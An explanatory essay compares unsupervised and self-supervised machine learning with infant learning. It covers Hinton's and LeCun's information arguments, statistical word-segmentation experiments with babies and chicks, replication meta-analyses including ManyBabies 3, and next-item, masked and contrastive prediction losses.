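# Learning from raw signals without supervision, compared with how infants learn

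## What counts as supervision, and the claim that infants learn without it

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. The examples often come with answers. To build a program that tells dogs from cats, people collect photographs, label each one "dog" or "cat", and let the program adjust itself until its output matches the labels. Labelling photographs costs much more than collecting them, so researchers have long wanted programs that learn from the photographs alone.

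Advocates of learning without supervision like to cite infants as evidence that it is possible. At six months, babies can tell one monkey's face from another, as they can with human faces. By nine months, they have specialised in human faces and lost the ability with monkeys. Between six and twelve months, they also get better at distinguishing the sounds of their native language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives both changes as examples of learning by observation, and parents presumably don't set out to teach either.

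Other researchers think the example of infants proves much less. Evolution has shaped a baby's brain, parents arrange its surroundings, and someone sometimes says "dog" while pointing at one. If infants' learning depends heavily on this help, a machine left alone with raw data is a poor copy of an infant, and people who build AI systems should expect to supply some equivalent. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "supervision", which writers use to mean quite different things.

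### Five ways to learn "dog"

In supervised learning, each example arrives with the right answer. For example, a father points at a spaniel and says "dog", or a program gets a photograph labeled "dog". The learner guesses, compares its guess with the answer, and changes a little so that the next guess will be closer.

Reinforcement learning replaces the answer with a score. The child points at a cat, says "dog", and gets no smile. A program picks a label and receives a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The learner finds out how well it did but not what it should have done, and after one wrong guess among a thousand animals there are still 999 to choose from. (Some programs also score themselves, for instance by counting anything new as a reward. No outside judge is involved then.)

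In unsupervised learning, the learner gets neither correct answers nor scores. A child watches animals go by in the park, and nobody comments on them. A program gets unlabelled photographs and sorts them into groups that look alike, or learns which kinds of ears appear with which kinds of tails. One group may end up containing all the dogs, but the program won't have learned that people call them dogs.

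Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning in which a program predicts one part of its input from another. For example, it might fill in a hidden part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, from the rest of the dog's body, or predict the next moment of a video or the next word of a sentence. The prediction can be checked against the actual input, so nobody has to write down the right answer.

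Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, such as ten labelled photographs of dogs and a million unlabelled photographs. A child who has watched dogs for a year and then hears the word "dog" five times is in roughly the same position, and the word may do little more than name a group the child has already formed.

Toddlers learn through a mixture of supervision, reinforcement and exploration. In *Unsupervised learning*, Graves and Clancy (2019) describe a toddler whose grandmother points out ducks, which is supervised learning, and applauds a finished puzzle, which is reinforcement learning. They add that toddlers spend the vast majority of their time just exploring. That is plausible, but they offer it as an observation, not a measurement.

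Supervised and self-supervised learning use nearly the same mathematics. In both, a learner f receives an input x_in, and training adjusts f to reduce the average mismatch between its output f(x_in) and a target x_tar over all the examples. A person supplies the target in supervised learning, whereas in self-supervised learning, as Dupoux and colleagues formulate it, a "task generator" cuts each raw sample into an input and a target. They note that someone still has to design the task generator, which usually takes considerable expertise.

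Supervision is a signal from outside the learner that gives the right answer or judges the learner's answer. Labels are supervision, and so are smiles if they depend on whether the child was right. Assistance selects, orders or simplifies what the learner encounters, or responds to the learner, without giving the answer. A mother who holds a picture book open at a page with one large dog is assisting, and so is an engineer who removes blurred photographs from the training set. Pointing at the dog is also assistance, but saying "dog" while pointing is supervision.

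### Turing's child machine

The proposal to model a learning machine on a child is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a machine able to hold a convincing conversation would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it.

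Turing wrote that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and other experience that isn't education. He hoped the mind at birth would be simple, with little built-in mechanism, like a new notebook with many blank sheets. An experimenter would build one child machine, try teaching it, then try another, taking the place of natural selection but working faster.

Turing also noticed a limit on teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a long poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing's remedy was to let the teacher convey more information, for example through orders in a symbolic language. He also thought it worth trying to give a machine good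 sense organs and teach it English as people teach a child, with things "pointed out and named", which would now be called supervised learning. Later writers started from much the same limit but looked to the senses, rather than the teacher, for more information.

### Counting bits

The best-known version of their argument comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped develop neural networks. These are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths are called weights, and their closest counterpart in the brain is the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells.

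Hinton (2006) points out in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* that the information a label provides for setting the weights is at most the logarithm of the number of possible classes. With 1,000 classes, that is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit.

In a November 2014 question session on Reddit, preserved as *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), Hinton estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds. If each synapse needs one constraint from experience, the brain must take in 10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 10⁵ constraints every second. An adult who called out one of a thousand names every second, day and night, for a child's whole life would provide only 10¹⁰ bits, a ten-thousandth of the requirement, and real children hear far fewer labels. Hinton concluded that the brain must do a lot of unsupervised learning,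 because only perception, including the sense of the body's own position, could provide constraints at such a rate.

Hinton had made the same case for vision alone in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005), using estimates of about 10¹³ synapses, a few hundred million seconds of seeing, and millions of bits a second. Three hundred million seconds at one million bits a second gives 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about thirty for each synapse. He also argued there against evolution as the source of the weights, because natural selection works on fitness, a single number per creature, and has had only a few million generations. He bet that evolution had contributed mainly a learning algorithm and that experience supplied the rest.

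The argument had some support from machines. Across many images of a dog, the dog's position, size, shape and colour explain most of how the pixels vary together, and some of these hidden variables also predict the label well. So it makes sense for a program to look for the variables first, without labels, and use the labels afterwards. Hinton did this with small images of handwritten digits. His network learned three layers of features from the images alone, and he then used the labels to tune it gently. It misread about 1.12% of the digits, compared with 1.6% for the best published network of the usual supervised kind on the same version of the task, in which the program gets no prior knowledge of the geometry of images. The gain was modest, and the network still had labels for every training image.

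The counting argument treats each synapse as an unknown that needs its own piece of evidence, but a network can learn well from labels that carry far fewer bits than it has weights. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, had 60 million weights and learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. At 10 bits each, the labels carried at most 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per weight. This was too little to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises accidents of its examples, so the builders added mirrored and shifted copies of the photographs and switched units off at random during training. With those measures, AlexNet outperformed all earlier systems. For some years afterwards, supervised training on large labelled collections largely displaced the unsupervised first stage in computer vision (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack, 2020, *The Next Big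 Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*).

It is also unclear how many of the bits that arrive through the senses are useful. A video of a dog on a lawn contains the motion of every blade of grass, and a learner that used its capacity on the grass would learn little about dogs. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, similarly argues in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that nobody can predict video pixel by pixel, so a system should first find a representation, an internal code, that drops the unpredictable detail, and make its predictions there. On that view, a learner needs 10⁵ constraints a second, but how much useful information the senses supply is unknown.

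The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapse strengths one by one, so Hinton looks right on this point. But genes can still set the brain's overall wiring and give a newborn preferences about what to look at, and those could strongly affect what the infant learns from its 10⁵ constraints.

Labels still cannot supply most of the information in an adult brain. The bit counts don't measure how much help infants get from other people, though. A parent who turns a baby towards the dog adds no label bits but changes what the baby senses.

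### LeCun's cake

LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, illustrated the same comparison in a 2016 lecture by describing intelligence as a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. He based the sizes on the amount of information in each training example. He estimated that a reward provides a few bits now and then, a label perhaps 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting part of the input millions of bits.

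LeCun called the cake "predictive learning" in that 2016 lecture and "self-supervised learning" in another in February 2019, according to *Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020). By then he considered "unsupervised" a loaded and confusing word, because prediction gives the learner more signal than labels do, while the word suggests it gets less.

Since 2024, LeCun has used a newer estimate, this one of how much a young child has seen. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds, and the two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them. At one byte per fibre per second, that comes to a little over 10¹⁴ bytes, which LeCun compares with the text used to train a large language model. He had earlier allowed ten bytes per fibre and got 10¹⁵, so the figure is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Even the lower rate is about 16 million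 bits a second, some 160 times what Hinton's calculation requires. Much of that data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next.

Prediction has worked best on text, which LeCun did not expect. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that he had already worked on predicting video for at least ten years, hoping that such a system would understand how the physical world works, and that video has proved much harder. This complicates the comparison with infants, who start with sights and sounds and get to text years later.

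### Are infants unsupervised?

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, two of them infant researchers, make the claim carefully. They call infants the closest biological parallel to unsupervised machine learning, because infants too must form useful representations from unlabelled data, and they limit the comparison mostly to the first twelve months. Most of their paper, though, describes what infants have that a typical machine lacks. Newborns have a partly organised brain and built-in preferences, such as one for patterns with more detail in the upper half, as in a face. Infants perceive the same events through several senses. Their input changes as their eyesight and movement develop, they choose what to attend to, and other people adjust to them. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues also ask whether parenting an algorithm would make its learning supervised, and answer that it would be "something in between".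 Parents give some direct feedback, but in their view parents matter more for guiding the infant towards the next thing it is ready to learn. Most of this falls under assistance as defined above.

Mike Loukides takes nearly the opposite view in O'Reilly's *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, seeing "surprisingly little unsupervised learning" in people. He grants that the first steps towards language may be unsupervised, but argues that after the first "ma-ma-ma" a child learns amid constant feedback and praise. A toddler may need only half a dozen examples to tell cars from houses, but needs an adult to say which is which, and adults do this labelling without noticing.

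The observation is a good one, but it also supports the case for learning without labels. Six labels that separate two classes carry six bits at most. Nobody could learn to see from six bits, so the toddler must already have had a representation in which cars and houses were far apart, and the labels attached words to it. That is semi-supervised learning, with nearly all of the learning done without labels. Loukides also mentions the folktales in which a child raised by wolves never learns to talk with people. Even if the stories were true, the children would have missed both speech and feedback, so we couldn't tell which of the two mattered.

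Hernandez-Garcia goes further and calls purely unsupervised learning an illusion. Parents point at things and name them. Young zebra finches depend on the reactions of adult females when learning to sing. Scenes change slowly, so the brain can use the fact that what it sees now is probably what it saw a moment ago. Evolution is a kind of earlier training in which natural selection provides the supervision. In self-supervised learning, people invent the tasks, and the mathematics is the same as in supervised learning. Hernandez-Garcia concludes that AI needs more supervision and richer kinds of it.

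Many of these facts are undisputed, but they are very different from one another. Naming a dog is supervision by any definition, and so is a listener's reaction if it depends on how good the song was. The slowness of the visual world is a property of the input, and involves no judgment from anyone outside the learner. Natural selection acted on the infant's ancestors and gave the infant a starting point and an inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. If all of this counts as supervision, then nothing learns without supervision, but only because every learner has some bias, and the claim no longer has any bearing on whether a baby needs someone to tell it things. Hernandez-Garcia's complaint about terminology is still fair, because people who hear that a system learned "without supervision" often take it to mean without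 human help, which is almost never the case.

### Four questions under one name

Much of the argument comes from treating several questions as one: whether a learner can find structure in raw input without being given any answers, whether that structure is the one somebody wants, how much input the learner needs, and who chose the input.

On whether structure can be found there is little real disagreement. Even Loukides expects unsupervised learning to help by sorting inputs into unlabelled categories.

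It is harder to tell whether the structure a program finds is the useful one. A program given ten thousand photographs of pets may well divide them into lawns and sofas, since the background fills most of the picture. That division is real, and nothing in the photographs marks dogs as more important than lawns. There are proofs that data alone leave such choices open. Graves and Clancy observe that a network trained with labels only to name the main object, by contrast, is liable to ignore everything else, including backgrounds that another task might need. Structure is therefore useful only relative to some task, and an experimenter who reports that a program has discovered dogs has normally added a readout, a procedure that turns the program's representation into answers about whether a photograph shows a dog.

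Claims about how many examples infants need often go wrong over what counts as an example. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues say that infants learn from relatively few. Hernandez-Garcia replies that people underestimate how much a child takes in, and quotes a machine-learning paper in which a child learns what a giraffe is from a single picture in a book. Both views can be right, because a child who has seen one labelled giraffe has had very little supervision but a great deal of data, from thousands of hours of seeing moving, solid, partly hidden things, many of them animals.

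The choice of input gets the least attention, perhaps because neither "supervised" nor "unsupervised" refers to it. A newborn sees mainly what caregivers bring into view, while a program is trained on what engineers have collected and filtered. Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun, now make this reliance on engineers a central criticism of AI. They describe children as switching between learning modes by themselves, as when a toddler with a new toy bangs it about, copies another child, follows an adult's instructions or imagines what it could do. In AI, they argue, each mode is a separate method with its own data, and human experts decide which data to use, in what order and when to stop. Experts also make these decisions for the later training on human judgments that shapes how a model behaves. Dupoux and colleagues call this learning "outsourced" to people. A system can therefore complete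 its first stage of training without any labels and still depend on people to choose all its data.

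## Finding structure by counting and predicting

When a father says "look at the puppy", he produces one almost unbroken stretch of sound. A baby who knows no words has to discover that "puppy" is a unit and "thepup" is not. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, point out that pauses don't reliably fall between words, and that parents seldom say a word by itself. Stress helps in English, where most two-syllable nouns and verbs begin with the stressed syllable, but other languages differ, so a baby has to learn that cue too.

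In every language, syllables within a word occur together more often than syllables from neighbouring words. In "pretty baby", "pre" is usually followed by "ty", but "ty" can be followed by many different syllables, because many things can be pretty. The transitional probability measures this by dividing the number of times a first item is followed by a second by the number of times the first occurs. A learner that tracked these probabilities could find words without anyone pointing them out. Psychologists call this kind of learning, from exposure alone and without reward or instruction, statistical learning.

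### Two minutes of nonsense

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether babies can use statistics to find words in continuous speech. They invented four words, *tupiro*, *golabu*, *bidaku* and *padoti*, and had a speech synthesiser recite them for two minutes in a flat voice, without pauses or stresses. Each word occurred 45 times, in random order but never twice in a row. Part of the recording was *bidakupadotigolabubidaku*.

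The twelve syllables all differ, so the counts are easy to work out. The syllable *bi* occurs 45 times, and *da* follows it every time. *Ku* also occurs 45 times, but it ends a word, so any of the other three words can come next.

| Pair | Times the first syllable occurs | Times the pair occurs | Transitional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| bi → da | 45 | 45 | 1.0 |
| da → ku | 45 | 45 | 1.0 |
| ku → pa | 45 | about 15 | about 0.33 |
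| ku → go | 45 | about 15 | about 0.33 |
| ku → tu | 45 | about 15 | about 0.33 |

A learner who cuts the stream wherever the probability drops recovers exactly the four words.

Babies can't report what they have learned, so the experimenters measured how long they listened. Babies who have grown used to a sound tend to listen longer to a different one. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in a booth with a light on either side. When the baby turned towards a blinking light, a loudspeaker repeated one three-syllable string until the baby looked away for two seconds, or until fifteen seconds had passed. The parent listened to music through headphones to avoid cueing the baby.

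In the first experiment, 24 babies listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to nonwords, which used syllables from the stream in orders that had never occurred. A baby could tell them apart just by noticing that some syllables had never followed each other.

The second experiment, with 24 other babies and a new set of words, was harder. Its test strings included "part-words" such as *pigola*, which babies had heard whenever *daropi* came before *golatu*. Every syllable pair in *pigola* was familiar, but *go* followed *pi* with a probability of only 0.33. The babies listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to part-words for 7.60. This difference of less than a second was notable because most theorists of the time held that children hear too little language to learn its structure and must be born with much of it. Bates and Elman, commenting in the same issue of *Science*,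 wrote that the experiment had proven "that babies can learn".

But the babies had heard each word 45 times and each part-word only about 15 times, so they may simply have reacted to how often they had heard each string. To rule this out, Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, made two of the words twice as common as the other two. A part-word that straddled the two common words then occurred as often as a rare word, and only the transitional probabilities differed. Babies still distinguished these part-words from the rare words.

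Thiessen and Erickson (2013), in *Discovering Words in Fluent Speech*, used the same design with five-month-olds. The words *dapu* and *dobi* occurred 90 times each and *diti* and *bugo* 45 times each, so the part-word *pudo* occurred as often as the word *diti*, 45 times. They give the probability at word boundaries as 33%, but for this pair it is 45 out of 90, or 50%. Only ten babies took part, and they listened to part-words for 8.10 seconds and to words for 6.78.

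Thiessen and Erickson also describe how babies could use one statistical pattern to learn another. A baby who has extracted a few dozen English words by transitional probability can notice that most of them begin with a stressed syllable, and then use stress to find new words. This account fits the finding that when the two cues conflict, babies go by transitional probability at seven months and by stress at nine months.

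No one gave the babies any answers, but the experimenters chose what they heard. A stream of four equally long words, each repeated 45 times in two minutes, is much easier to divide into words than real speech. When Johnson and Tyler mixed words of two and three syllables in 2010, the effect disappeared. Cutting wherever the probability of the next syllable dips also does badly on transcripts of what English-speaking parents say to children. *Universal Grammar, Statistics or Both?* (Yang, 2004) reports that only about 40% of the "words" this method produced were real, and that it missed more than three quarters of the actual words. Most words in such speech have one syllable, so there is often no high probability inside a word to contrast with the low one at its edge.

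### Counting single sounds

A baby also has to learn which differences between sounds matter in its language, and counting could help with this too. The consonants in "da" and "ta" differ mainly in when the vocal cords start to vibrate, and that timing can take any value. English speakers produce two clusters of values with few in between, while speakers of a language without the contrast would produce one cluster.

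Maye, Werker and Gerken (2002) tested whether babies could use the number of clusters to tell whether sounds belong to one category or two. They made a series of eight sounds that ran in small steps from one consonant to another, and played them to babies of six and eight months for a little over two minutes. One group heard mostly sounds near the two ends, so a graph of how often each sound occurred would have two peaks. The other group heard mostly sounds from the middle, which gives one peak. Afterwards, only the two-peak group reacted to the difference between the first and last sounds, although both groups had heard those two sounds equally often.

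The same mathematics lets a program sort unlabelled photographs into groups, as the previous section described. A program can decide how many categories there are without labels by fitting one bell curve and then two to the same measurements and checking which fits better. Aslin and Saffran describe the baby's task similarly, as judging the shape of an entire frequency distribution.

The evidence that babies do this is weaker than textbook accounts suggest. Cristia's (2018) meta-analysis, *Can Infants Learn Phonology in the Lab?*, pooled the later experiments and found that the close replications, taken together, did not reproduce the original result, although looser ones gave it some support. Real speech is also messier than the laboratory series, because different speakers and neighbouring sounds shift the values until the clusters overlap.

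### From counting to predicting

The machine methods that come closest to this are forms of self-supervised learning. The simplest is next-item prediction. The program sees a sequence x₁, x₂, and so on, and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. When the real one arrives, the program pays a penalty, called the loss:

L = −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the program gave to the item that actually came. The loss is 0 bits if the program was certain and right (p = 1), 1 bit if p was one half, and 1.58 bits if p was one third. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss.

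On the babies' stream, a program that gave all twelve syllables equal probability would have a loss of log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits per syllable. The best possible program has no loss inside a word and a loss of 1.58 bits at each boundary, which averages 0.53 bits per syllable. To reach that average, its predictions must equal the transitional probabilities, because the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. So on this stream prediction and counting lead to the same probabilities, and the loss jumps wherever a new word begins. Elman had shown something similar in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) by training a small network to predict the next letter of sentences without spaces. The network's errors were large at the start of each word and shrank towards the end.

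Prediction does better than counting when the useful clue is further back. In "the dogs near the tree bark", the word just before the verb is "tree", so a table of word pairs would lead a learner to expect "barks". To expect "bark", the learner has to take "dogs" into account. It could count longer sequences, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten words, and nobody hears more than a tiny fraction of them. Counts give no estimate of what follows a sequence the learner has never heard, because the transitional probability is zero divided by zero.

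A neural network avoids this problem because it doesn't keep a separate entry for each sequence. It turns the words so far into a representation and predicts the next word from that. If "spaniel" and "terrier" appear in similar sentences, the network can lower its loss by giving them similar representations, without being told that both are dogs. What it learns about spaniels chasing balls then also improves its predictions about terriers. This sharing across sequences is the main thing that prediction adds to counting, and it lets a network give sensible probabilities to sentences that no one has written before.

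Masked prediction hides some items and asks the program to restore them from everything on both sides:

L = −log₂ p(xₘ | all the visible items)

The hidden item is xₘ, and the formula is like the previous one, except that the program may also use what comes later. In "the ___ barked at the postman", the helpful words come after the gap. BERT, a language system that Google released in 2018, learned from sentences with about 15% of their words hidden. Image systems often hide much more, up to three quarters of the picture, because neighbouring patches look so alike that a program could fill a small gap by copying its surroundings. For pixels, engineers usually replace the logarithm with the squared difference between the predicted and actual brightness.

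Both methods make the program spell out the missing part, which is wasteful if the missing part is a lawn. Contrastive learning only asks the program to recognise it. Take two overlapping pieces of one photograph, a and b, and some pieces d from other photographs as decoys. The network turns each piece into a representation, and s(a, b) is a score for how similar two representations are. The loss is:

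L = −log₂ [ exp s(a, b) / ( exp s(a, b) + Σ exp s(a, d) ) ]

The fraction is the true partner's share of the total score. With 255 decoys, a network that can't tell the candidates apart gives the true partner 1/256 of the total score, so its loss is 8 bits. If the partner scores far above every decoy, the loss is close to 0. The decoys are necessary because without them the network could make every pair match perfectly by giving all photographs the same representation.

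The network only has to find something that the two pieces share and the decoys lack, without reproducing details such as blades of grass. Although the training uses no labels, a person still determines part of what the network learns by deciding which pieces count as partners. If an engineer changes the colours of one piece before pairing them, the network learns to ignore colour, which is fine for telling dogs from cats but bad for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

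### How strong is the infant result?

These results show that the signals contain structure that machines can find, but not whether babies find it as reliably as the first experiments suggested.

Black and Bergmann (2017), in *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*, collected 20 papers covering 68 independent samples and 1,454 babies aged about four and a half to eleven months. They expressed each result as an effect size, g, the difference in listening time divided by the spread between babies. The two original experiments had effects of 0.40 and 0.38. The 17 samples that closely replicated them averaged 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.40. The average over all 68 samples was 0.09, and the interval included zero. However, many of the 68 added other cues, and in 16 of them researchers deliberately set stress or some other cue against the probabilities, so the smaller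 average is weaker evidence about the basic ability.

Among the 17 close repetitions, the average effect was 0.32 in experiments with synthetic speech and 0.02 in those with a human voice. This difference is awkward for a theory about how babies learn from people. Babies may be unable to pick up the probabilities from a more complex sound in two minutes. Or they may be able to, but some then prefer the familiar words and others the new strings, so the two preferences cancel out. An earlier meta-analysis of natural speech, by Bergmann and Cristia, found a preference for familiar words, of about the same size in the opposite direction. Black and Bergmann consider the second explanation more likely. They also warn that if researchers count a preference in either direction as success, without predicting which, they will get more successes by chance.

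The studies were also too small, with a median sample of 22 babies. If the true effect is 0.21, a study of that size has a 16% chance of a significant result, and an 80% chance would require 180 babies. With so little power, a failed replication is weak evidence against the effect, and a successful one probably overstates it. The clearest conclusion from the meta-analysis is that babies as a group can track transitional probabilities in synthetic speech, though the effect is small by this measure. It is still unclear how much this helps them learn a real language.

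### Chicks

Experiments on eight-month-olds cannot show whether the ability is there from the start, because they have already had eight months of experience. Wood, Johnson and Wood (2019), in *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability*, note that human infants do not seem to track transitional probabilities between shapes until about five months. In an experiment by Kirkham and colleagues, described in the review *Statistical Learning Across Development*, even two-month-olds preferred a random order of coloured shapes to the order they were used to, though they may have noticed only that one sequence was more regular.

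Researchers can hatch chicks in the dark and control everything they see. Chicks also imprint on the first conspicuous thing they meet and later approach it, so their preferences are easy to measure. In *Unsupervised statistical learning in newly hatched chicks*, Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2016) showed chicks a stream of shapes for two hours. The shapes came in pairs, arranged like the babies' syllables. The second shape in a pair always followed the first, while the probability of a transition between pairs was 0.5 because repeats were allowed. In a six-minute test, the chicks spent 37% of their time near the familiar sequence and the rest near one in a different order. Santolin and colleagues concluded that statistical learning may work fully from the start of life in birds that can walk and see at hatching.

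Wood and colleagues tried to reproduce this with more data from each bird. They registered their design in advance, raised 12 chicks alone in chambers where the only objects were shapes on screens, and tracked them by camera day and night. Each chick saw the sequence for a week and then took 5,600 minutes of tests. The chicks spent 49.4% of the test time near the familiar order, and no chick differed reliably from chance. When choosing between familiar and new shapes, they spent 65.2% of the time near the familiar ones. So the method could detect learning, and the chicks had learned what the shapes looked like but apparently not their order.

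The original team responded by testing another 128 chicks of a different breed, 64 of each sex. Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex*, found that females spent 64% of the time near the familiar sequence, while males spent 46%, which doesn't differ reliably from half. In earlier imprinting research, females often preferred familiar things and males new ones. Wood and colleagues had not determined the sex of their birds, so opposite preferences in males and females might have cancelled out. Santolin and colleagues add that a chick's preference shows in the first few minutes, and that a week of testing could erase it or even make the bird imprint on the new sequence.

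The cancelling explanation doesn't fit the data well. If half the birds had behaved like the females in the 2020 experiment and half like the males, the average would have been about 55%, but the 95% interval in Wood and colleagues' data runs from 47.0% to 51.8%. Some birds should also have scored clearly above chance and others below it, but none did. The point about long tests is harder to dismiss. Wood and colleagues found that the chicks did no better than chance on any of the seven test days, but each day's figure averages hours of testing, so a preference that lasted only a few minutes would not show. However, both sexes preferred the new sequence in 2016, while in 2020 only females showed a preference, and it was for the familiar sequence. Different breeds may account for that, but a theory that allows a preference in either direction is hard to refute. To settle the question, the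 two groups would have to agree on the breed, the sex of the birds and the length of the test.

### Do probabilities yield words?

Endress (2025) argues in *The specificity of sequential statistical learning* that even if babies track transitional probabilities, they may not know any words as a result.

In the main experiment, adults listened to the streams from Saffran and colleagues' second experiment, with each word played 90 times instead of 45, and then said or typed the words they remembered. Those who heard the continuous stream remembered hardly anything, and what they produced often ran across word boundaries. But when they had to choose between a word and a part-word, they tended to choose the word. Other adults heard the same words with a short silence after each, and they recalled some of them.

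Endress explains this with Hebbian learning, a simple mechanism that links two things when they are active in the brain at the same moment. The trace of *bi* hasn't faded when *da* arrives, so the link between them gets stronger each time. After enough repetitions, the links mirror the transitional probabilities, and a string with strong links feels familiar. The mechanism doesn't store *bidaku* as an item with a beginning and an end. Endress cites experiments that played strings backwards, so that people had never heard them before, and people still found the strings with strong links more familiar than the others. On this view, statistical learning is good for predicting what comes next, but learning words requires a separate kind of memory.

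The same distinction applies to the next-syllable predictor described above. Its loss jumps at each word boundary, but it contains no list of words. To get one, somebody has to pick a threshold and add a readout that cuts the stream wherever the loss exceeds it.

Thiessen and Erickson, by contrast, favour models in which learners store clusters of syllables. They point to experiments in which babies attached a name to an object more easily if they had first heard that name inside a continuous stream. That looks like more than a feeling of familiarity, although strong links between syllables might be enough to make a name easier to learn. Endress's participants were adults, and repeating nonsense aloud is a demanding test that can't be given to eight-month-olds. The safest conclusion is that the babies in 1996 could tell frequent transitions from rare ones. Their listening times can't show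 whether they had found words, in the sense of units they could go on to use.

Endress also doubts that babies often need to segment long unbroken streams. Speech comes in short phrases, each with its own melody, and even newborns hear the breaks between them. A baby's typical problem would then be whether to divide "thebaby" into "the" and "baby" or into "theba" and "by". In a second experiment, adults tracked the probabilities mainly in continuous streams and much less when the stream came in short pieces, as Endress thinks real speech does.

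### Rules

Another experiment on babies is often mentioned together with the 1996 one, but has recently fared much worse. Marcus and colleagues (1999) played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllable triplets that followed one pattern, either ABA, as in *ga ti ga*, or ABB, as in *ga ti ti*. The test triplets were made of new syllables, as in *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Transitional probabilities can't distinguish these triplets, because *wo* and *fe* never occurred in training and every count is zero. Yet 15 of the 16 babies listened longer to triplets that broke the pattern they had heard, on average 40% longer. Two further experiments gave almost the same result. Marcus and colleagues concluded that babies have a second ability, to learn abstract rules over variables such as A and B, and that simple networks of the kind Elman used couldn't learn such rules.

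Other researchers soon built networks that reproduced the result, so it did not show that learning by prediction was insufficient. Today's language models, trained first to predict the next word, easily continue such patterns with invented syllables, though they have seen far more examples than any baby. Later studies also cast doubt on the result itself. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 babies and found that babies learned such patterns mainly from things that meant something to them, like speech or pictures of dogs. The average effect size was about 0.25, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments. A Dutch team then repeated one of those original experiments with the same recordings and 96 babies, and found no evidence that they learned the pattern.

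*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest test. It analysed data from 650 babies aged five to twelve months, whom 30 laboratories in 16 countries had tested with the same sounds. The researchers published their plan before collecting the data, and had calculated that even 400 babies would very probably reveal an effect of 0.1. Babies listened equally long to triplets that followed their pattern and triplets that broke it. The 95% interval extends to a difference of about 3% in either direction, compared with 40% in the original study. Only one of 31 samples showed a significant effect, roughly what chance would produce. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring attention made no difference.

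Visser and colleagues also report strong evidence for no effect: their data are about 30 times more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. That figure assumes in advance that effects of any size are equally likely, which favours "no effect", so the narrow interval is better evidence. The new recordings differed from the originals because they had to suit babies with 33 different home languages, and some overlooked feature of the originals could have mattered. But the Dutch replication used the originals, and a general ability to learn rules should not depend on such details. Two follow-up projects are measuring pupil size and blood flow in the brain instead.

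This result concerns rule learning and does not directly test word segmentation. *ManyBabies 3* put 1.2 seconds of silence between triplets, so the babies did not have to find boundaries, and it tested them on new syllables, so they could not use transitional probabilities. A baby could do well on the 1996 task and fail this one. The failure still bears indirectly on the 1996 result, because that result and the original rule-learning result both rest on small differences in listening time among two dozen babies or fewer, measured with similar procedures in the same period. Black and Bergmann estimate that a convincing test of segmentation needs 180 babies, which is feasible for a project that can recruit 839.

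### Too many things to count

The babies' stream had only twelve different syllables, but a learner could have counted many things besides which syllable follows which. For example, it could have counted which syllable comes before each one, which comes two places later, which vowels follow each other regardless of the consonants, or how often a syllable beginning with *b* comes after one ending in *o*. Some of these counts would pick out the four words, but most would not. Aslin and Newport (2012) describe the difficulty as choosing the right structure from an infinite number of candidates, in a reasonable time and without an instructor to explain the principles.

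Aslin and Saffran, two of the three researchers who ran the original experiment, now count this among the main challenges for the theory. They propose that learning proceeds in layers, each narrowing what the next has to consider. A baby who hears speech as syllables tracks sequences of syllables. Once it knows some words, it can track sequences of words and so begin learning grammar.

Learning by counting and predicting works at every level except the first. A baby has to hear syllables before it can count them, so it can't have learned to hear them by counting. Aslin and Saffran therefore argue that statistical learning needs constraints, some from earlier learning and some from evolution. Programs that learn from text have the same problem, which engineers solve by dividing the text into units before the program makes its first prediction.

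## Why the data alone do not settle what is learned

Listening for longer would not have helped the babies choose among the many patterns in *bidakupadoti*, because all of them were there. Mathematicians have proved that, for many kinds of data, two quite different explanations can fit equally well everything a learner could ever observe. A learner who settles on the right explanation must then prefer it for a reason that did not come from the observations.

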